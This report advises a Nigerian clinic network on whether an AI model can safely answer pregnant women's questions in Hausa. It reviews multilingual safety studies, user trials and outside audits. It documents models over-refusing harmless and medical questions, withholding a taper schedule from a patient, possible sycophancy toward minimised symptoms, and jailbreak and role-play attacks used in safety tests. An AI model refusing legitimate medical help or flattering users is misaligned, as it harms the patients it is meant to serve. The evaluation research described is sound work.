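Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts in English and half of its other responses are harmful. Its unsafe rate is 10%. If it refuses just 30% in Yoruba, but writes so poorly that only one in seven of its other responses is harmful, its unsafe rate is still 10%, even though its refusal rate is 50 points lower. According to the Yoruba study, a lower unsafe rate than in English may therefore reflect either better safety or poor comprehension.

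*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that changing the language could also have opposite effects on direct and adversarial requests. Adversarial prompts often place a request inside a long role-play. Models' answers to these prompts were less harmful in other languages than in English. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 51 in other languages and 73 in English. The researchers think the models were worse at following the long instructions in those languages, rather than safer. The test also limited every answer to 768 tokens. Many languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing, so more answers in those languages were cut off before they became specific enough to score as harmful.

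Model size explains only some of the differences. Gemma-2-9B had almost no gap on MultiJail, while Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, had a large one. The developer's safety training probably matters at least as much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translated prompts as on the English originals, while Llama failed most often in English.

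The label "low-resource" covers very different languages. MultiJail's examples are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and Bengali has far more online text than Hausa or Twi. Safety results also differ between African languages. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma and Llama refused more harmful prompts in Swahili than in Yoruba, while Qwen refused nearly twice as many in Yoruba as in Swahili. A developer that reports good results in Swahili has therefore not shown that its model is safe in Hausa.

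Bad translations seem to matter less overall, though they can matter for individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the raters found poor or noticeably flawed wording in 11%. Some translations had replaced a crime with a harmless act, so refusing was no longer the correct response. Across the whole test, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language.

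Testing a prompt only once can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that models responded less consistently in low-resource languages, where more prompts received a safe answer on some attempts and an unsafe one on others. If a nurse at the clinics tries a question in Hausa once and likes the reply, the next woman to ask it may get a different one.

### Translated and localised prompts

Even a well-translated prompt may not describe the circumstances of the women writing to the clinics. They will use local names for illnesses and remedies, and many will mix in English or leave out the special letters of formal Hausa. A localised prompt, rewritten for local institutions, idiom and circumstances, is closer to such a message. But if a model fails on it, the cause could be either the language or the content.

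The main experiment in ROK-FORTRESS separates the effect of language from the effect of local content, using English and Korean. Its 1,235 tasks concern national security and public safety. For 670 of them, professional translators prepared four versions: English with American content, Korean with American content, English with Korean content, and Korean with Korean content. The other 565 had no local content, so they needed only an English and a Korean version. Fourteen models responded to the tasks, and a panel of model judges scored each response from 0 to 100 according to how much harmful detail it contained and how serious that detail was.

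Changing the language from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, while changing the content from American to Korean lowered it by about 4. Lee and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought unfamiliar local content would get past safeguards built around American examples.

Much of the language effect came from the wording of the prompts. Experts had refined the English versions by trying them repeatedly on mostly American models, and translation may have spoiled the tricks. When the team reduced each prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences, the average effect of Korean shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer in the same direction for every model. The five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often.

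The plain requests are the more relevant test for the clinic network, because pregnant women don't disguise their questions. The open models, the kind the network would use for Option B, were less safe outside English on that test. But Korean has far more online text than Hausa, so the size of the effect may be different in Hausa.

The effect of local content is less clear in other work. In LoDNA, localised Hausa prompts scored lower along the English arrow than literal translations did in all three models, but localised Amharic prompts scored higher in Qwen2.5. The likelihood of a standard refusal phrase hardly changed in either language. Lee and colleagues also note that two other Korean test sets found more harmful answers with localised prompts. One set adapted prompts by machine, and the other used images and new questions about sensitive Korean topics. Researchers seem to mean several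 things by localisation, so a deployer should find out what a study changed before relying on its result.

### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

Most of this research is about harmful requests. The clinics are more likely to hurt someone by giving a bad answer to a reasonable question, and a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still answer such questions badly in the patient's language.

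Aziz and colleagues provide an example in the translated multiple-choice exam they ran to check that their changes had not damaged the models. Before any changes, the three models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. The exam offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Gemma-2-9B, which refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, scored 28.9% on the Swahili exam. The way the team ran the exam may have lowered the scores, and patients don't ask multiple-choice questions. Even so, a clinic should not take a high refusal rate as a sign that a model knows the answers.

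Models may also refuse questions they should answer. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In ROK-FORTRESS, some models refused harmless requests up to twice as often in Korean as in English. A woman who describes heavy bleeding and gets a refusal may be as badly off as one who gets wrong advice.

Scoring rules can reward such refusals. Zhang and colleagues instructed their model judge that unqualified medical advice for high-stakes decisions breaks the safety policy. That rule makes sense for a general chatbot, but a clinic's service could improve its score under it by refusing the medical questions it was built to answer.

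Other answers are unusable. The native speakers who read the LoDNA outputs found repetition, invented content, and switches into unrelated languages. AfriqueQwen is a version of Qwen adapted for African languages, and its comprehension was better in Hausa and Swahili than in Twi and Amharic. It also showed the most noticeable tendency to comply with harmful requests in English. The network might reasonably consider a model like this for its Hausa, but it would have to check the model's safety separately.

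If the service looks up documents before answering, the language of those documents may also affect the answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) kept harmful requests in English but translated the web pages the models read into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. Closed models refused 49.1% of the requests with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones, and 9.0% of their answers based on translated pages mentioned difficulty with the language. Refusals barely changed for models of 27 to 31 billion parameters, although their runs with English and translated pages had different output limits. A network that gives its model a Hausa health leaflet should therefore check that the model can read it.

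Sycophancy is harder to judge, because the studies by Lee, Zhang, Aziz and Oppong and their colleagues did not test for it. A woman might write that she is bleeding but her mother-in-law says this is normal, and ask the model to confirm it. The studies do not show whether a model that would disagree with her in English would also do so in Hausa.

### Hausa under the two options

With Option A, the network can be fairly optimistic about harmful requests. Most of the recent frontier models in the MultiJail replication were about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in high-resource languages, and newer models may well do better. This evidence is indirect because MultiJail has no Hausa prompts. The network should look for results on the exact model it plans to use, because Mistral Large 3 would have been a poor choice on the same evidence. It also needs results on health questions in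 Hausa, which refusal tests cannot replace.

With Option B, until someone shows otherwise, the network should assume that the developer's English safety results do not carry over to Hausa. The small models in these studies mostly became less safe in low-resource languages, and LoDNA, which does include Hausa, gives no reason to think Hausa is an exception. Neither Aziz nor Oppong and their colleagues tested gpt-oss, so it might do better or worse than the models they did test. Compression to 4 bits could also change how it does.

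A filter may not make up for this. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* mentions two filters whose developers report coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but those developers rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Abdullahi and colleagues found that filters built mainly for English became much less accurate when researchers fully localised the prompts to African languages. If a filter's documentation lists Hausa, the technician should still ask whether the test messages were translations or came from Hausa speakers.

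Aziz and colleagues propose a more direct fix. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to adjust the point at which a model treats a prompt as harmful. Across the three models and six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones averaged 12.7%. The fix needs access to the model's activations, so it is possible only under Option B, and it would take more skill than the network's technician is likely to have. It also would not improve the model's medical knowledge.

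Under either option, the network could translate each message into English, let the model answer in English and translate the reply back. The model would then work in the language its developer tested most. But if the translation software turned "bleeding" into something milder, the model would respond calmly to the milder symptom, and the woman reading the reply in Hausa would not be able to tell that the message had been mistranslated.

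## Checking the users and the help around them

Even a correct answer in good Hausa can help one woman and harm another. Suppose the service tells two women to go to the clinic if their symptoms get worse. One lives ten minutes away and can safely wait. The other lives half a day's journey away and may set out too late if she waits until she feels worse. A test that scores only the reply would give it the same mark in both cases. The network's nurses know both kinds of patient, so they can find many of these problems without testing anything.

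### The same answer for different users

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score changes when the scorer knows who is asking. They put general questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, illness, isolation and access to help. A model judge then scored each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a user with one of these profiles.

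The responses scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. The same responses scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For users with medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice hardly changed. For highly vulnerable users, both kinds of advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

Users might close this gap by describing their circumstances, so the team added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new responses. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score. Scores for users with medium vulnerability barely improved. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals thought most relevant and those ordinary users said they would mention, and the two lists were very similar.

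No human expert checked the judge's scores. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the same pattern appeared across three models and two subjects, but the same judge scored all of them, and it may give almost any advice a lower score when a profile mentions poverty or illness. They trust the direction of the result more than its size.

The experiment also used single messages, which left no room for follow-up questions. The clinics' service could begin by asking how many weeks pregnant the woman is, whether she had problems in an earlier pregnancy and how long it takes her to reach a clinic. The network can also put facts that apply to nearly all its patients into the system instructions.

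### People using a model

A model's test score doesn't measure how well people do with the model's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues provide the best-known evidence in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two written medical scenarios to respond to as if they were the patient. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

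Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
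|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The models did not help people choose what to do, and people who used them were worse than the control group at naming what might be wrong. People using the models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%.

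The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their results when tested alone, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Even when a model had named a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones.

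The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model's response focused on the word "pre-eclampsia", a dangerous condition of pregnancy, although it was not central to the scenario. One participant explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

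Tests without human users did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios, while people using it were right less than 20% of the time. The team also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. A supplier that has tested its service only on simulated patients therefore can't tell the network how well it will work for women.

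### Would newer models do better?

The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by the time the study appeared. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a larger trial, which compared a language model with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people. That trial ended in July 2025, so its results would also describe an earlier generation of models.

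Newer models do seem less sensitive to how patients express themselves. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title mainly on five frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But every message included the patient's main complaint and the history of the illness, information that Bean's participants often left incomplete. The researchers also tested two models with 4 billion parameters, closer to what the network might use under Option B, but left them out of the main analysis.

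The design of the service may matter as much as the model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of a tool that takes people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States. Clinicians rated conversations with the structured tools as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and about as safe. All three groups used AI, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without it. The ratings are still a reason for the network to ask a few set questions before the model answers.

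### Answers for patients and for doctors

Women will write to the service as patients, while a developer may have tested its model on questions from clinicians. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models matching cases, presented once by a patient and once by a doctor. In one case, a patient has ten days' supply left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and cannot see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five of its responses to a psychiatrist, but in none of its responses to the patient. It did warn the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested where to seek another prescription. A doctor might defend withholding the schedule, because ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

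Gringras scored what each response left out on a scale from 0 (the user has a workable way forward) to 4 (the model did not engage at all). Across 22 pairs of cases and five models, responses to patients scored 0.38 points worse than responses to doctors. He excluded GPT-5.2, which returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, probably because it ran out of tokens.

The size of the gap depends on the scorer. The 0.38 figure came from Opus 4.6, which was partly scoring its own responses. Scores from a separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, showed a gap of 0.22, mostly from Llama 4, with almost none for Opus. Scores from two other judges showed smaller gaps that could be due to chance. The paired questions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so the gap can't be attributed to the user's identity alone.

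Gringras, a physician, also had Opus check each response against a list of necessary actions he had written. Models completed 68.9% of the actions likely to trigger their caution when a patient asked and 82.0% when a doctor did. For other actions, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%, so general carelessness towards patients is an unlikely explanation for the larger gap. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not describe how models handle everyday questions.

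The judges disagreed partly about how much credit a referral should get. Under the rules that Gemini 3 Flash used, a response that gives the user at least one workable way forward cannot score worse than 1. Two doctors using the same rules gave one of Opus's refusals in the sedative case a perfect score because it referred the patient to other services. In northern Nigeria, the same referral might send a woman to a service she cannot reach.

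### Where institutions are stretched

For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more complex and valuable tasks, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were usually more cautious. Where institutions were already short of capacity, models had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists. This can widen access to help but also makes harm more likely and more serious, because there may be nobody to correct a mistake.

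The interviews can't show how often such harm occurs, and none of the three fields is medicine. The regional comparison is also rough, because several of the examples come from wealthy places such as Singapore, where small claims tribunals use a chatbot to explain procedures to people without lawyers. But it suggests that a developer who expects a professional to check the output may have the wrong user in mind. None of the AI companies that Popken and Raman spoke to reported evaluating harms in many countries at once.

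### "See a doctor"

Many health answers end by advising the user to see a doctor. In a safety argument, this advice counts as a safeguard only if the model gives it, the user follows it and reaches a clinic in time, and someone there can treat them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of replies to women in danger advise them to go to a clinic, and 80% of the women who get this advice set out. In a town where 95% of those who set out arrive in time, 72% of the women in danger reach a clinic in time (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95). In a village where only 30% arrive in time, the figure is 23%. The model's replies are the same in both places, so a developer that measured how often the model gives the advice would report 95% for each.

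The model may also understate how urgent the situation is. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergency cases, the service advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When the message mentioned that family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6), but it suggests that the woman whose mother-in-law calls her bleeding normal could be at risk even in English. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) cautions that exam-like test formats also affect how often models appear to make such mistakes.

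Sending everyone to hospital would avoid missed emergencies but cause unnecessary visits. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 45.5% of all cases, and it tended to err by overstating the urgency. An unnecessary visit may take an afternoon in a city, but a family in a remote village might spend a month's savings on the journey and then ignore the next warning.

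A notice that AI can make mistakes is a weak substitute for a reachable clinic. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that detailed warnings lowered people's trust in health answers without making people more confident about when to rely on those answers. A woman who trusts the service less might disregard a correct instruction to leave at once.

### A nurse behind the model

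The network could have a nurse approve each reply, or take over when the model is unsure. This would probably prevent more harm than any wording in the system instructions. But nurses would not catch every mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of clinical questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. That fell to 35% when the doctor thought a source cited by the model supported its answer. A nurse might do better if she decides how urgent the message is before she reads the model's reply.

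Human review also takes time. If the service receives 400 messages a day and each check takes five minutes, the network needs about 33 hours of nursing time every day. If nurses check only the 10% of messages that the software flags, they need a little over three hours, but no nurse will check a woman's message if the software fails to flag it. Women will also write at night, so the network needs nurses available then.

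When a developer's evidence comes from a supervised trial, a deployer without similar supervision cannot reuse the result. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation in one hospital study and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

A safety argument that relies on human backup has to include who provides it, at what hours, in which languages, how quickly they respond and how many cases they can handle. Without these details, a deployer can't tell whether the clinician who "remains in the loop" will be awake when a user needs help.

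### The cost of having no service

Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care. But their control group had the internet in their own language and a national health service. Without the service, many of the women in northern Nigeria might ask a relative, buy medicine from a stall or wait. If it would get some of them to a clinic in time, refusing to launch it could lead to deaths.

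Suppose that 1,000 women with danger signs would write to the service, and that a share *s* of them would go to a clinic in time without it. Assume that good advice persuades 40% of the others to go, while false reassurance keeps 10% of the first group at home. The net number of extra women who reach care is then

1,000 × [0.4 × (1 − s) − 0.1 × s].

If half the women would have gone anyway, the service gains 200 and loses 50, so 150 more women reach care. If 90% would have gone anyway, it gains 40 and loses 90, so 50 fewer reach care. The break-even point is 80%, so the same model, with the same error rates, would save lives in a district below that level and increase deaths in one above it.

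One weakness of this argument is that the gains and losses fall on different women, and someone who would have gone to the clinic has reason to object if the model's reply persuaded her to stay at home. Where existing care is poor, the argument could also justify almost any product that is better than nothing. The network could instead send every pregnant woman a fixed list of danger signs in Hausa, or run a nurse's phone line for a few hours a day. It would be fair to compare the model with the best alternative the network can afford. A fixed list is cheap and cannot falsely reassure a woman by misreading her message.

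The network should therefore estimate what its patients do now before deciding how much risk to accept. It should also count the women who already ask a general chatbot, since their alternative to the network's service is an AI service with no link to a clinic.

### Questions the network can answer without testing

The network's nurses and managers can answer these questions in an afternoon. Most answers are the same for Options A and B, because the choice of model does not change the patients or the roads.

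| Question | Answer for the clinics | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Who would a wrong answer hurt most? | Women far from a clinic, teenagers, and women with earlier complications | Judge replies with these women in mind |
| What will users leave out? | Often the stage of pregnancy, past problems and travel time | Ask set questions first |
| Can users recognise a bad answer? | Mostly not | Do not count on them as a check |
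| Can they reach the help the model recommends? | In some villages, not at night or in the rainy season | Give an earlier deadline for leaving, and a number to call |
| Who takes over from the model? | Nobody, under the present plan | Set up a nurses' rota and state its hours |
| Who else may see the reply? | Relatives who share the phone | Keep sensitive details out of messages, and do not assume one phone means one patient |
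| What would users do without the service? | The nurses have a rough idea, which varies by district | Start where the fewest women now reach care in time, if they can travel |
| How would the network learn of harm? | From women who come to a clinic and mention the advice | Call back a sample of users who did not come |

The service could do the most good in districts where women now have the least help, but referrals are also least likely to work there. Unless the network can arrange transport or a nurse on the phone in those districts, it might do better to start in a district where women can reach a clinic but often don't realise that they need to.

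## Using assessments made by outside bodies

The nurses know their patients, but they don't know how often a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa. Someone with more staff and better access may already have measured something close to that. Nonprofits, government institutes, companies that rank models and a few specialist auditors publish assessments of AI. Before relying on one, the network needs to know who paid for it, what the assessor could see, what they tested, and how closely that resembles a pregnancy advice line.

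### Assessors inside the developers' offices

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR's staff will read that material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

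OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what this access makes possible. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody could have found this from the public version. However, the finding concerns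 research speed, so it doesn't help a deployer judge whether a woman in northern Nigeria will get good advice about bleeding.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that assessors depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Other testers told Axios in July that they sometimes had days with a model instead of weeks, and shared a single connection with strict usage limits.

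Money can create a similar dependence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies, and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. A donor with no say over the results is less worrying than a paying client, but a nonprofit might still hesitate to upset people who supply more than a third of its income. Transluce at least publishes the figures, so readers can take them into account.

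Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement applies only to the developers, so auditors will have no reason to inspect a deployer, such as a clinic that uses a developer's model.

### More confidence in the same claim

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with a check of their systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can trust an audit's result.

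| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
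| AAL-4 | Checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

A higher level gives more confidence in the developer's claims but doesn't extend them to more languages or users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network thinks a developer's safety claim has an 80% chance of being true and, if true, a 50% chance of holding in the clinics. The chance of both is 40%. An audit that raised the first figure to 99% would increase the combined chance to just under 50%. Without an audit, evidence about Hausa and the network's own configuration that raised the second figure to 90% would increase the combined chance to 72%.

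Some of the proposals would help deployers more directly. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover unintended failures, such as false medical information, as well as misuse. They also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The technician could compare a list of assumptions with the network's own settings in an hour. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need protection from dependence on the companies they audit, and call for new ways of paying auditors.

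The access that suits an auditor may not suit a deployer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an evaluator can only send prompts and read answers, from grey-box and white-box access, which expose some or all of the model's internals. The paper considers it a handicap to test only the product on sale, because its safeguards can hide what the model can do. Under Option A, though, the network would use the product on sale, so it could learn more from a modest test of the public service than from a deep study of a version without safeguards.

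### A government test in ten languages

Government institutes have run the closest thing to a test of the network's language problem. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), so they did not need a developer's permission.

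They started with 699 English prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's instructions or safeguards), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Native speakers checked the machine translations. A third language model classified each response as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not. Human annotators then reviewed these classifications, and their decision was final where they disagreed with the model.

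On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but all languages were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of them gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. They did best on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, they did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one and 14% for the other.

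The Kiswahili results differed greatly between Gemma and Mistral, by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. The institutes did not say which results belong to which model, so a deployer choosing between the two cannot tell from them which did better.

The model judge often disagreed with the human annotators:

| Language | Share of verdicts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
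| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the judge had accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. An assessor who relied on the judge alone would therefore tend to overstate safety. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

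Human annotators had difficulties too. The Canadian team judged Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright there, so a prompt that used it could not test for copyright violation. Most languages had few annotators, some had only part of the prompt set, and the reported results come from one run per language. Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative and say their main aim was to improve test methods.

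The exercise supports the general warning that English results may not carry over to other languages, but the clinics can't use it to estimate how large the difference would be. It did not include Hausa or questions from patients, and newer versions have since replaced both models. Its prompts and testing software are public, however, so a university or ministry with Hausa speakers could build on them to add Hausa.

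### Public safety trackers

Public trackers are more up to date. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and scores named versions on 17 benchmarks, whose questions the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also measures sycophancy, which matters more to the network because a sycophantic model could agree when a woman says her mother-in-law calls her bleeding normal. The tracker's summary page doesn't break down results by language.

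Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. It combines five tests and gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. These setups roughly match Options A and B before the technician adds any filters. However, the filters may explain part of any gap in scores between a closed and an open-weight model.

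The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, as well as privacy, which depends heavily on context. Many of the clinics' concerns fall into those areas. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also release models, helped to write the list of harms that accompanies the index. Their involvement doesn't make the scores wrong, but the list reflects what large companies fear most.

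Two days later another company, Arena, published a table for AI agents, which use tools as well as answer questions. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each to 15 open-weight models five times, in a sealed environment without internet access. Other models scored the results. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way.

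MiniMax M3.1 Flash failed in 44.2% of runs. If those failures were spread randomly across requests, it would have failed at least once in five tries on about 95% of requests (1 − 0.558⁵). It did so on 68.3%, so its failures cluster on particular requests. If wrong medical answers cluster in the same way, a model with a good average score could still mislead one woman after another who asks the same question about bleeding.

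In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in another comparison of agents. The network's service would only answer messages, so results about agents are little evidence of its safety. They could become relevant if the service later let the model book appointments or look up patients' records.

### A pledge on languages

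The network could not learn from any of these trackers how well a model performs in Hausa. In September 2026 a large group of organisations promised work that might provide this information. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI now serves poorly to use AI tools in their own language and voice. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, along with Data Science Nigeria and Masakhane, a community that builds language technology for African languages.

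The signatories plan to build open language data, benchmarks to track progress, and working tools, and to reach people safely. The commitment contains no test results and doesn't mention Hausa, so a developer's signature isn't evidence about its current model. The network could still write to the Nigerian signatories, who may know of unpublished Hausa test material or people able to review it.

### Audits of systems in use

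A few auditors have examined AI where people use it. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe how their organisation, Eticas, audited Robot Laura, a system that predicts when hospital patients in Brazil will deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the work, and the developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. It was also most likely to underestimate the risk for younger women. Eticas advised telling hospital staff, who could act on this information.

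In an earlier audit, Eticas examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. The model had a reassuring score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children. But at the threshold officials used, it missed about one in four of the children the authorities separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its builders had excluded that age group from training and testing. The organisations that commissioned the audit never released the report.

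Outside assessments are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for outside audits and assessments of AI already in use in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty published in the past decade. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

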